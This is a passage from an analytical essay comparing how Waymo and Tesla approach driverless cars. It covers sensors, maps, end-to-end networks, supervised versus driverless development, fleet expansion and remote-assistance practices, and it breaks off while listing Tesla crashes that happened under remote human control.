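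Other experiments differ on how much lidar contributes. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared two nearly identical models for driving through simulated roadworks. Over 211 routes, the camera model scored 63.0 and the one with added lidar scored 64.4. Lidar added 2.6 points in storms, but the camera model scored slightly higher in fog. However, both cars used a separate lidar to control their speed and stop for obstacles, so neither relied on cameras alone. The experiment therefore tested whether lidar helps a car choose its path, but not whether it helps with controlling speed and stopping, for which distance measurements probably matter most.

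*AppleVLM* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its driving score was 59.2 with all its inputs, 33.6 without lidar and 29.8 without camera images. Such a test exaggerates a sensor's value if researchers remove the sensor without retraining the network. *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) found no benefit from feeding learned lidar features into the planner. When its system processed only a tenth of the camera image, the error in the planned path was 0.540 metres with those features and 0.537 without. However, the system still used lidar measurements to choose which tenth to process. *PRIX* (2025), a camera-only planner, rivalled the best multi-sensor planners, though its developers still consider lidar important for robustness.

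On balance, these experiments suggest that lidar and radar affect capability, but how much depends heavily on how the software uses them. The experiments can't show where Dolgov's ceiling lies, because a network that scores 54 in CARLA breaks rules or crashes within a couple of kilometres, while Waymo and Tesla are arguing about failures that happen once in hundreds of thousands of miles. A simulator also reproduces only the glare, dirt and spray that its programmers included.

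### What a detailed map adds

A high-definition map records the exact position of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. Waymo describes it as a kind of memory. When spray hides the lane markings or a junction has an odd layout, the map gives the car a good estimate of where the lanes go, and the car's computer can devote more of its processing to whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that better AI can't fully make up for a missing map or missing sensors.

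A map can help a self-driving car without being essential, a possibility Musk's argument against maps leaves out. He warned that cars which need maps fail when the street changes, and argued that if a car doesn't need a map, making one is a waste of time. But someone who knows a street well drives it more smoothly than a visitor and can still cope when it changes. For a car to do the same, its software must be able to reject the map when it is wrong.

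Suppose the map shows two open lanes, but a road crew has closed one with cones. The car must detect the cones, recognise that they form a boundary, give that boundary priority over the mapped lane, and then find a path through. It may drive into the closed lane if it misses the boundary, or stop for a few stray cones at the kerb if it overrides the map too readily. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier system that switched between following the map, the painted lanes and the edge of the roadworks. It depended on choosing the right mode, using rules that engineers had written for layouts they could foresee.

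A car without a map avoids this conflict, but it still has to work out the new layout. Sahu and colleagues measured how accurately their models traced the edges of roadworks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed edges and invented ones. The camera model scored 0.715 in simulated towns like those in its training data and 0.174 in unfamiliar towns. The lidar version scored about the same, with 0.721 and 0.164. In this test, accuracy depended far more on whether the town was familiar than on whether the model used lidar.

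Maps should lower the failure rate where they are accurate, but may raise it where they are out of date, depending on how well the software detects the errors. Waymo also has to pay to map a city before serving it and to keep the map current, which it now does largely with AI. Elluswamy told investors that Tesla needed relatively little work to enter each new city, and that this work would keep shrinking until the company could open whole states at once. Needing less work mainly makes expansion cheaper and faster, and does not show that the cars will drive well in a new city.

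### From a chain of modules to one network

Traditional self-driving software passes data through a chain of modules. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 12 mph. A prediction module estimates where each object will go. For example, the cyclist might swing out to pass a parked van. A planning module then chooses a path and speed that leave enough room.

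Engineers can inspect each step of a modular system. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, they can find out whether it failed to detect the cyclist, predicted the wrong movement or chose a bad path. But someone has to decide in advance what information the planner receives. If the format has no place for a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, the planner never gets that clue. Programmers also have to write rules for weighing one consideration against another, such as whether to cross the centre line to give the cyclist more space. Elluswamy said at a 2025 conference that Tesla had liked the modular approach because it was easy to debug, but had found "codifying human values" very difficult, Understanding AI reports.

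Tesla replaced most of that chain with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. The network learns the trade-offs involved in manoeuvres such as passing a cyclist from many examples of driving, rather than from rules written by engineers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that this approach is displacing modular systems as the industry's main engineering and commercial strategy.

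Wayve, the British developer, took the same approach. It trains one *foundation model*, a large general-purpose network, to handle the whole driving task. The model uses the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Chief executive Alex Kendall contrasts Wayve's work with the habit of breaking driving into components and largely designing each by hand. Wayve argues that a single model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions because it has fewer hand-written assumptions to revise.

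People often use "end-to-end" to mean a single network without parts, but the term describes how engineers train a system. Suppose that a perception module turns sensor data *x* into a description *p*, and a planning module turns *p* into a path *y*. In the older approach, engineers adjust the perception module until *p* matches objects that people have labelled, and they build the planner separately. In end-to-end training they measure the error *L* in the final path. For any adjustable number *a* inside the perception module, calculus gives its effect on that error:

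∂*L*/∂*a* = ∂*L*/∂*y* × ∂*y*/∂*p* × ∂*p*/∂*a*

The training program then changes *a* slightly in whichever direction reduces *L*. The perception module learns to pass on whatever helps the car drive well, including clues no engineer thought to list. The calculation works only if small changes in each part produce small, computable changes in the next. The parts can still be separate and have different jobs. As Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

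### Waymo's hybrid and Mobileye's separate channels

Waymo has tried the single-network design with EMMA, a model built on Google's Gemini and published in 2024. EMMA turned raw camera images directly into a planned path, a list of objects and a description of the road. It handled complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic round a crash, better than traditional modules did. But it was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power, and Waymo treated it as research rather than as software for its taxis.

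In December 2025 the company described what its taxis use instead. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* sets out a model with three large parts:

- The *sensor-fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects together with *embeddings*, strings of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself. This part has to be fast, for example when a child runs out from behind a parked car.
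- The *driving vision-language model* works from camera images and uses Gemini's general knowledge to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
- The *world decoder* takes in the results from both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

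Waymo trains all three parts of its model together and uses errors in the final decision to correct every part. The full model is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses it as a "teacher" to train a smaller "student" with the same structure. Separate software in the car then checks each path the student proposes.

Waymo's vision-language model resembles EMMA, and the fusion encoder makes up for EMMA's weaknesses in speed and geometry. Lidar matters most to the design in this encoder, which matches lidar distances to camera pixels to locate each object.

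Mobileye, the Israeli supplier, has proposed a third arrangement, which it calls True Redundancy. One channel builds a complete picture of the road from cameras alone, and another does so from radar and lidar. Waymo combines the data from all its sensors early on. Separate channels let engineers test each one by itself. If each channel makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing a channel for an error rate of one in 10,000 hours is feasible, but testing a whole car for one in 100 million would take an enormous fleet.

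The calculation depends on the channels' errors being independent, but Cao and colleagues' results suggest that camera and lidar errors overlap a good deal. Separate channels may also miss a pedestrian that the combined data would reveal, for example when the camera picks up only a faint shape and the lidar only a few stray points. And if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both.

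### Similar networks, different proof

Timothy B. Lee, comparing the companies in Understanding AI, writes that Tesla's supporters have an outdated picture of Waymo as dependent on hand-written rules. He also doubts that Tesla's and Wayve's systems are as simple as advertised. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the company has written about an emergency reflex that could use data from other kinds of sensor. Lee suspects that every developer will need a fast, precise component like this, because large networks are slow and make mistakes. He suggests that Wayve and Tesla may play down such components because investors like the idea of a radical break.

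Lee makes a good case about the networks but a weaker one about the whole car, since Waymo could delete its sensor-fusion encoder only by giving up most of what it gets from lidar. The companies also disagree about where the technology is heading. Tesla and Wayve expect simple designs to outperform complex ones as developers add more data and computing power, as has often happened elsewhere in AI. Waymo lists the benefits of fewer, larger models among its ten lessons, but says it will use whatever works best and has so far found that three parts work better than one.

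Waymo's main objection to a single network is that nobody can properly check it. Its fourth lesson is titled "You can't build trust with a black box". If one network turns pixels into steering, engineers can see that it made a mistake but not why, and they can't easily tell what else might cause the same mistake. With separate parts, they can check that the encoder found every object in a scene whose contents they know. In the car, the validation layer tests each proposed path against the laws of physics and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

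This is a strong argument for having checks, but it doesn't show that a single network can't be validated at all. Waymo's own parts exchange learned embeddings as well as lists of objects, and testing the lists doesn't cover what the embeddings contain. A company with a single network could also add an independent checker. EMMA showed that one network can output the objects it has detected alongside its path, although nothing guarantees that the path is based on those objects. Any developer can also count how often its cars fail, whatever their design, but the developer of an opaque network has to rely much more on that count, which takes a great many miles.

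The validation layer should improve capability somewhat, because it stops some bad decisions before the car acts on them. Being able to inspect the parts mostly makes a system easier to prove safe, without changing how it drives on a given day. However, a company whose only evidence of safety is mileage may have to keep employees in its cars longer than a rival with equally good software, which will make its system look less capable to outsiders.

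## Can a supervised driver-assistance system grow into a driverless one?

Waymo and Tesla both want to run cars that need no human supervision. Waymo removed the driver early, but only in a small area, which it has since expanded. Tesla started almost everywhere with a human supervising, and planned to remove the supervisor once failures became rare enough.

Waymo also began with supervised cars, and trained operators sat at the wheel for years. Kothari notes that the company took a decade to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles. The two companies disagree about whether the software can become driverless mainly through supervision by ordinary customers across the country.

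### The case for starting everywhere

A large fleet encounters more of the unusual events that a driverless car has to handle. According to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the third quarter of 2026. Just over 100,000 users in nine EU countries had driven 160 million kilometres (about 100 million miles) with it in the roughly six months since the first European approval. Waymo's whole fleet, at 3.9 million driverless miles a week, would take about as long to drive that far, yet the European users are only about 6% of Tesla's total. If drivers come upon a particular kind of accident once every 10 million miles, those European users would have encountered it about ten times.

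Tesla's customers pay for its cars, while Waymo has to fund every vehicle it adds. Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that a software update would make millions of Teslas already on the road fully self-driving, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet.

The promise that a supervised car can later become driverless looks doubtful for older Teslas. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest, reports that Musk has since blamed a hardware flaw for limiting the computer in about 4 million cars to an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a "lite" version of the software for these cars, trained to imitate how the full version drives. The cars can still supply data, but they may need new computers before they can drive without supervision.

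The last premise is that one general system needs little work in each new city. Andrej Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, argued for it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, an essay sceptical of both Tesla and Waymo, quotes him at length. Karpathy said that Waymo got an early start by fitting its cars with many sensors but had few cars because they were not economical, while Tesla had chosen "the more scalable strategy". He is hardly a neutral judge of Tesla's approach, and he admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system.

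### What another nine costs

Karpathy calls the remaining work a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Dolgov thought each nine takes about ten times as much effort as the last, but Karpathy thinks they all take the same amount. He guesses that Tesla achieved two or three nines in his five years there.

If a team takes one year to get from 99% to 99.9%, reaching 99.999% would take it another two years by Karpathy's estimate and another 110 years by Dolgov's.

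Part of the disagreement may arise because some people count engineering effort and others count miles. Engineers might need 100 examples of a failure to fix it, however rare it is. If it happens once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive 100 million miles to collect them, and the next nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, will take a billion. Tesla's owners can drive those distances. Its driverless taxis had covered nearly 2 million miles in total by the end of September, which is too few. A huge supervised fleet could therefore keep the engineering effort for each nine roughly constant, provided that the failures that matter show up in supervised driving.

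Tesla says version 15 of its software, which began reaching North American owners on 21 November 2026, handles key safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version (凤凰网科技, *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会*, 2026). If that means one twenty-fifth as many failures, this one release gained 1.4 nines, about half of what Karpathy remembers from five years. But Tesla chose the scenarios, and the software may have improved much less in others.

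A reliability percentage is ambiguous without a unit. Musk's target of 99.999% would allow one failure in 100,000 miles if he was counting miles, but one in 500,000 miles if he was counting five-mile trips.

### What the supervisor hides

Waymo points out that when a supervisor takes over, developers have to guess what the software would have done. For example, if a Tesla hesitates behind a delivery van parked in its lane and the owner steers round it, the car might have gone round by itself three seconds later, or pulled out in front of a bus.

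How an owner handles a problem is still useful for training, and so is a recording of a hazard such as a mattress on the motorway, whoever was driving. Supervised miles are much less useful for teaching a car to recover from its own mistakes, because a careful owner rarely lets a mistake develop. A driverless car may have to work out what to do when it is stranded halfway across a junction after the light has changed.

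Simulation can fill some of this gap. Waymo warns in its fifth lesson that replaying a recording is not enough, because the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the software does. If the simulated car brakes where the real one kept going, the truck behind may drive through it. In a closed-loop simulation the truck brakes too, so developers can see what a mistake leads to, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. Any developer can build such a simulator, so this objection weakens Tesla's case but does not defeat it.

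Fallback is a harder problem for Tesla because its supervised cars rely on the owner to take over. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that employees currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely and that Tesla has not finished the software that would let an owner recover one, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The owner of a stuck Model Y can drive it away, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel, so Tesla has to provide another way to move it.

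### Why people watch a good system badly

Around 2013, before Waymo existed as a company, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways if they agreed to keep watching the road. Cameras inside the cars recorded people using their phones and putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. Google gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that would need no human supervision.

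Having a paid safety driver in the car doesn't remove the danger. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its driver was looking at a phone.

Supervising a driver-assistance system gets harder as the software improves. Volunteers whose tracker Fortune described in 2025 logged a critical disengagement about every 340 miles, or roughly three a month for someone who drives 1,000 miles a month. If critical disengagements became 100 times rarer, that driver would have to step in about once every three years, perhaps with a second's warning. Cameras that track a driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone, but they are less likely to detect someone who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

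Suppose a system would crash 100 times per million miles without supervision, and its supervisors prevent 95% of those crashes, leaving five. The developer then improves the software so that it would crash only 25 times per million miles unsupervised, but the supervisors become less attentive and prevent only 80% of those crashes. The cars still crash five times per million miles. If the developer then removed the supervisors, the crash rate would rise fivefold.

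### The "false summit"

In August 2026, Waymo drew several of these objections together in the tenth of its AI lessons. It calls improving a Level 2 system until it becomes fully autonomous a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo argues that safe Level 4 driving requires a system built for the purpose, tested on closed courses and then "hardened" by driving with no human in the car. It says such driving exposes new situations that a supervisor or simulator might mask.

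Waymo named no rival, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* identified the target as Tesla. Waymo has a clear commercial interest here, because a competitor that could develop a driverless system with cheap cars and customers' data would make much of Waymo's head start worthless. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that he published the lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. Waymo offered no experiment comparing software that learned from supervised miles with software that learned from driverless ones. Its claim rests on its own considerable experience with only one of the two routes.

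The claim could mean that no company that starts with driver assistance will ever reach driverless operation. It could also mean, more modestly, that supervised miles are not enough and the company will still have to go through a careful driverless stage. Tesla's recent record is relevant to both readings.

### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla opened its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) reports that each car had a safety monitor in the passenger seat until January 2026. Tesla had begun testing cars with nobody inside by December 2025. *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 22 January Tesla started offering rides without a monitor in what Ashok Elluswamy called "a few" cars.

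The next day, Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that other cars carrying monitors were following the robotaxis that had none on board.

Tesla began offering unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April, then in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by 20 August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. If so, Tesla took about seven months to go from the first few unsupervised cars in Austin, its first city, to the whole fleet there. The Cybercab joined the Austin service on 3 September and later started in Dallas.

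Mileage rose quickly after Tesla removed the monitors. Tesla had counted 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July, and *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the total passed a million by 3 September. It nearly doubled again by the end of that month. The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on 2 December are harder to interpret. If all of them were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged almost 900,000 miles a week from the start of October, although its best week reported that month was 558,000. Very fast growth could explain the difference, but Tesla could also have included supervised miles.

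These events count against the stronger reading of Waymo's claim. Cars running software that grew out of a driver-assistance product now carry the public in several cities with nobody else aboard. The essay that quotes Karpathy concluded in late 2025 that Tesla's approach "turns out not to have worked" and that its taxi pilot had no technical purpose, but that conclusion now looks premature.

Tesla moved to driverless operation by choosing a small area, putting employees in the cars, taking them out of a few cars at a time, and then expanding city by city. This is much closer to Waymo's method than to the software update for customers' cars that Musk described. Billions of supervised miles may have helped Tesla start the driverless stage with better software, but Tesla still had to go through that stage.

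### Which route enters new cities faster?

Tesla went from its first unmonitored public ride to six cities in about six months. Waymo took about six years from its public opening in Phoenix to reach its fifteenth city. Tesla has been much faster on this measure, as one would expect if its software needs little work for each new city.

However, a count of cities doesn't show whether the taxis serve a few neighbourhoods or most of the streets in each one. Tesla has also expanded mainly in Texas and Florida, which Kothari points out have fewer restrictions than other states. Tesla still lists testing, permits and training for emergency crews among its preparations for new cities. It was preparing Phoenix and Las Vegas in July, and in December Musk still named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places for the Cybercab. Permits may explain some of that delay, but a general driving system doesn't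 remove the need for them.

Waymo has also sped up, and now drives 10 million miles in under three weeks with nobody at the wheel. According to the sceptical essay, Waymo's engineers likely give every street special attention, which would slow expansion, though each new area probably needs less of it than the one before. If so, Waymo is moving towards the general system that Tesla's supporters say only Tesla has.

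Tesla is a single case, so other companies could provide a better test. Wayve and Mobileye also work on driver assistance. If either removes the safety drivers from its taxi trials after much less driverless testing than Waymo needed, that would support the supervised route. The Chinese operators Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are less informative because they reached driverless service through taxi programmes with safety drivers, as Waymo did.

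### Vehicle cost and the size of the plan

Tesla began inviting customers to order the Cybercab in November 2026 at $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving subscription, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Five years of the subscription adds almost $18,000, for a total of about $48,000. That total isn't strictly comparable with the roughly $60,000 that Electrek has heard Waymo will soon pay for a taxi, because the first is a customer price, which may give Tesla a profit or a loss on the car, and the second is an operator's cost.

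Tesla's estimated cost advantage of $20,000 per car matters more the larger the fleet a company intends to run. For the roughly 2,000 cars in Waymo's commercial fleet in August 2025, it comes to $40 million, which is small next to the billions Waymo has raised. For one million robotaxis, a target in Musk's pay package, it would be $20 billion. A developer planning a few thousand taxis can therefore afford extra sensors that might let it remove the driver sooner, while one planning a million has more reason to wait for software that doesn't need them.

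Cheaper cars don't guarantee a larger fleet, because vehicle cost may not be what limits its size. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 82,000 vehicles from Jaguar and Chrysler, yet seven years later it was running about 2,000. The sceptical essay cites this as a sign that Waymo had not solved the driving problem. Karpathy blames the economics, and Waymo may also have been limiting its risk while it gathered evidence.

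Tesla's customers have paid for the cars that collect its driving data, but so far they have not paid for its taxis. Tesla says more than 1,000 Cybercabs are in Texas, and an outside tracker puts the whole Robotaxi fleet at about 1,300 vehicles. Customers' cars are not due to join the fleet until 2027, and their owners may hesitate. When an investor asked Musk about owning a Cybercab, he replied that "the taxi life is a hard life", because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars. If few owners are willing to accept that, Tesla will have to pay for most of its taxis itself, as Waymo does.

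## Where does each programme drive without a human aboard, and how much do remote staff help?

Waymo had about 4,000 taxis in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In the same month, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gave an estimate of 1,000 cars for Tesla's Robotaxi fleet.

Waymo says little about how it divides its cars between cities. Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates from around the start of September. Waymo's service areas in twelve metropolitan areas total at least 3,855 square kilometres (nearly 1,500 square miles). Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reports that in late October Waymo was adding almost another 250 square miles within a week.

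The table gives the date of each figure, with a dash where there is no reliable dated figure. The entries for Zoox and the Chinese operators come from company announcements and press reports from late 2025, so those fleets have probably grown since.

| Programme | Where it runs driverless | Square miles | Freeways | Hours and weather | Vehicles | Driverless miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
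| Waymo | 15 US metropolitan areas (Oct 2026) | At least 1,700 (Oct 2026, estimate) | In some cities (from Nov 2025); not yet in Dallas (Aug 2026) | Day and night (Feb 2026); little experience of snow (Mar 2026) | About 4,000 (Oct 2026) | 3.9 million (Apr–June 2026) |
| Tesla Robotaxi | Parts of six cities in Texas and Florida (July 2026) | – | – | – | About 1,000 (Oct 2026); over 1,300 (Dec 2026) | 558,000 (best week reported by Oct 2026) |
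| Zoox | Las Vegas and San Francisco (Nov 2025) | – | – | – | About 50 (Nov 2025) | – |
| Baidu Apollo Go | Several Chinese cities, among 22 served worldwide (Oct 2025) | – | – | – | Over 1,000 (2025) | – (250,000 rides a week, Oct 2025) |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen (Nov 2025) | – | – | – | 961 (Nov 2025) | – |
| WeRide | Beijing, Guangzhou and Abu Dhabi (Nov 2025) | – | – | – | About 750 taxis, some with safety drivers (Nov 2025) | – |
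| Aurora | Truck routes in Texas (Oct 2025) | Not applicable | Yes, most of each route | Day and night (Feb 2026) | – | – (100,000 in total by Oct 2025) |

Fleet size is a poor guide to how much driving a company does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than four million miles a week, or about 1,300 miles per car. In its best week, Tesla averaged about 560 miles per car if it had 1,000 cars. Some of Tesla's cars may have been waiting to enter service or carrying safety drivers, and miles driven with a safety driver would not count as driverless.

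Using state data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, but that nearly half of its miles there had no passenger. Those miles still count as evidence about its driving, because an empty taxi can hit a cyclist, but they are weaker evidence of how useful the service is.

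### Why square miles and city counts say little about difficulty

Phoenix was Waymo's largest service area in the September estimates, at more than 900 square kilometres. Atlanta's was less than a third of that size, but human drivers in the Atlanta area have 6.60 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.03 in Phoenix, according to Waymo's safety data. These rates cover the kinds of street that Waymo's taxis use, excluding freeways.

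Even the ranking of the cities depends on which crashes one counts. San Francisco has the highest rate of injury crashes among Waymo's cities, at 7.25 per million miles, but Atlanta has a higher rate of airbag-deployment crashes, at 2.99 against San Francisco's 2.13. A street that is hard for people may also be easy for software, because drink and tiredness cause many human crashes but don't affect a computer. A confusing detour, however, may stop a driverless car on a road where people rarely crash.

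The amount of driving per square mile can also vary widely. Waymo had over 900 cars in about 120 square miles of Los Angeles and over 500 in about 350 square miles of Phoenix, which is roughly five times as many cars per square mile in Los Angeles.

City counts are even less precise. When Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Der letzte Führerscheinneuling counted 13 metropolitan areas, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported 14 cities. In either count, Houston, with about 50 Waymo cars, counts the same as San Francisco, with over 1,200.

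The type of road a programme can use matters more than the number of places it serves. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in November 2025. Its Dallas service opened in February 2026, but by August the company had still not started testing on freeways there without a driver, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post for that city. Similar cars in Dallas therefore had to stay on ordinary streets. A general inability to drive on freeways probably doesn't explain the difference. Waymo may have lacked evidence about the Dallas freeways in particular, or may not have reached that stage of its plan.

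Waymo's safety data run to March 2026, and the company says none of the cities where it was then operating had significant snowfall. Denver does, so if Waymo keeps its taxis running there through a snowy winter, outsiders will learn more about its capability than they would from launches in several new Florida cities.

Regulatory approval also affects where Waymo operates. California's regulator approved wider service areas for the company in August 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026). Three of the five areas that grew in October were in California, but Nashville and Orlando grew in the same week, so the Californian permit explains only part of the expansion.

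### What fast expansion says about the software

Most of Waymo's growth is recent. The company served six cities in mid-February 2026 and 15 metropolitan areas by October, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). It added nine areas in under eight months, about the same pace as Tesla's six cities in six months.

Waymo has also shortened the period in which it admits only people from a waiting list. In Dallas this lasted from February until 4 August. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo took its first public riders at the start of September and opened the service to everyone about six weeks later, according to its *From the road* (2026) post of 14 October. The company may have found fewer problems in the newer cities, or it may have received more taxis, since a waiting list also limits demand while cars are scarce.

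A driving system *generalises* if it fails about as rarely on unfamiliar streets as on those where its developers trained and tested it. Fast expansion is weak evidence of this, because a company can also expand quickly by accepting more risk. A better test would compare how often per mile the cars crash, block traffic and request remote help during their first few weeks in a new city with the rates for the same weeks in a city where they already operated. If the rates are similar, the software has generalised.

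The choice of cities also affects how well an expansion tests the software. Tesla's driverless cities are all in Texas and Florida, so they share much of the same weather and state law. In December it was extending its Austin service to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, Kothari reports, and the Cybercab was due to start in Miami on the 10th. These expansions help customers but make few new demands on the software. Waymo is preparing to operate in ten foreign countries, including Japan, Singapore and England, where people drive on the left. Opening quickly and safely in one of them would be much stronger evidence that its software generalises, but so far the company has only plans.

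Money and vehicles also limit the pace. DiMauro reports that Waymo intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and to pay for them partly with $5 billion of debt. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also cites a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. With 4,000 extra cars, Waymo could put 50 in each of 80 cities. Whether it should do so depends on capability, which is a separate question from whether it can afford to.

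### A car stuck behind a truck

A driverless service may also rely on remote staff. A taxi might need their help, for example, when a delivery truck is blocking its lane, the only way past is through the oncoming lane, and the software can't tell whether the truck is parked or about to move.

With remote assistance, the car sends pictures and a request for help to a person in an operations centre. The person might reply that a truck ahead is parked, or suggest a path round it. The software still checks for oncoming traffic, times the manoeuvre and steers. A remote driver would have to do all of that from a video feed.

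Delay is much more serious for a remote driver than for a remote assistant who only advises the car. At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to hit something at the edge of a narrow gap. The same delay hardly affects an assistant who tells the car that a truck is parked, because the truck is almost certainly still parked 300 milliseconds later. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of this length can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

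If the connection drops, a remotely assisted car can wait or find somewhere to pull over because its own software is still driving, but a remotely driven car loses its driver mid-manoeuvre and needs an onboard system to stop it.

Aurora's remote staff can only advise its trucks. Aurora (2026) wrote to US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely, and that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox also ruled out remote driving in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of taxis available if necessary, so the size of its service depends partly on how many people are available to help.

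Waymo has a tool that falls between advice and driving, for moving a stopped car out of the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't call this remote driving, although the employee seems to decide both where the car goes and when. The company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

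### What Waymo told the Senate

Senator Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. The next day he questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), Peña revealed that some of the people who help Waymo's cars are based overseas.

The company gave details two weeks later. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, working from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Roughly half are in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police and other complicated events. The agents wait in a pool until a car sends a request, answer it, and go back to the pool. They don't watch particular cars.

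In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its software makes the driving decisions. A remote agent can suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject or delay the suggestion. In one video that Waymo cites, a car waits before taking a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist about to cross it. Waymo also says that agents play no part in avoiding collisions, because the car must react within fractions of a second and an agent's answer takes several seconds. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the operation and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that it followed industry guidance on remote assistance.

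Markey doubts that the software is a reliable check on bad advice, and he has one good example. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but the incident shows that it is less able to reject a false answer about something it couldn't interpret, which is probably why it requested help.

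Markey's complaint about remote agents in the Philippines is weaker. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres and 150 milliseconds for its American ones. The extra tenth of a second would matter to a remote driver, but hardly matters when the whole exchange between car and agent takes seconds. Markey also objects that the overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences. This seems more relevant, because an agent who misremembers an American traffic rule may pass the mistake on to the car. Waymo says it trains the agents in local road rules.

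The hearing caused some excitement among people who suspected that driverless cars had human drivers all along. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, argues that the admission was not shameful and that the industry should talk openly about the partnership between people and automated vehicles. I think that is right about the existence of remote help, which Waymo had described publicly in 2024. But Waymo declined to say how much help its cars receive.

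### Tesla crashes with a remote person driving

Tesla permits remote driving, which it described in a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026 as a last resort for rare cases in which every other form of help has failed. The remote employee can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla's reason for allowing it is that a car stuck in a bad position can move at once, instead of waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it.

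Three crashes show what can go wrong. Electrek (2026) describes the first two from reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA:

- In July 2025, a taxi in Austin would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote employee took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote employee drove the car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

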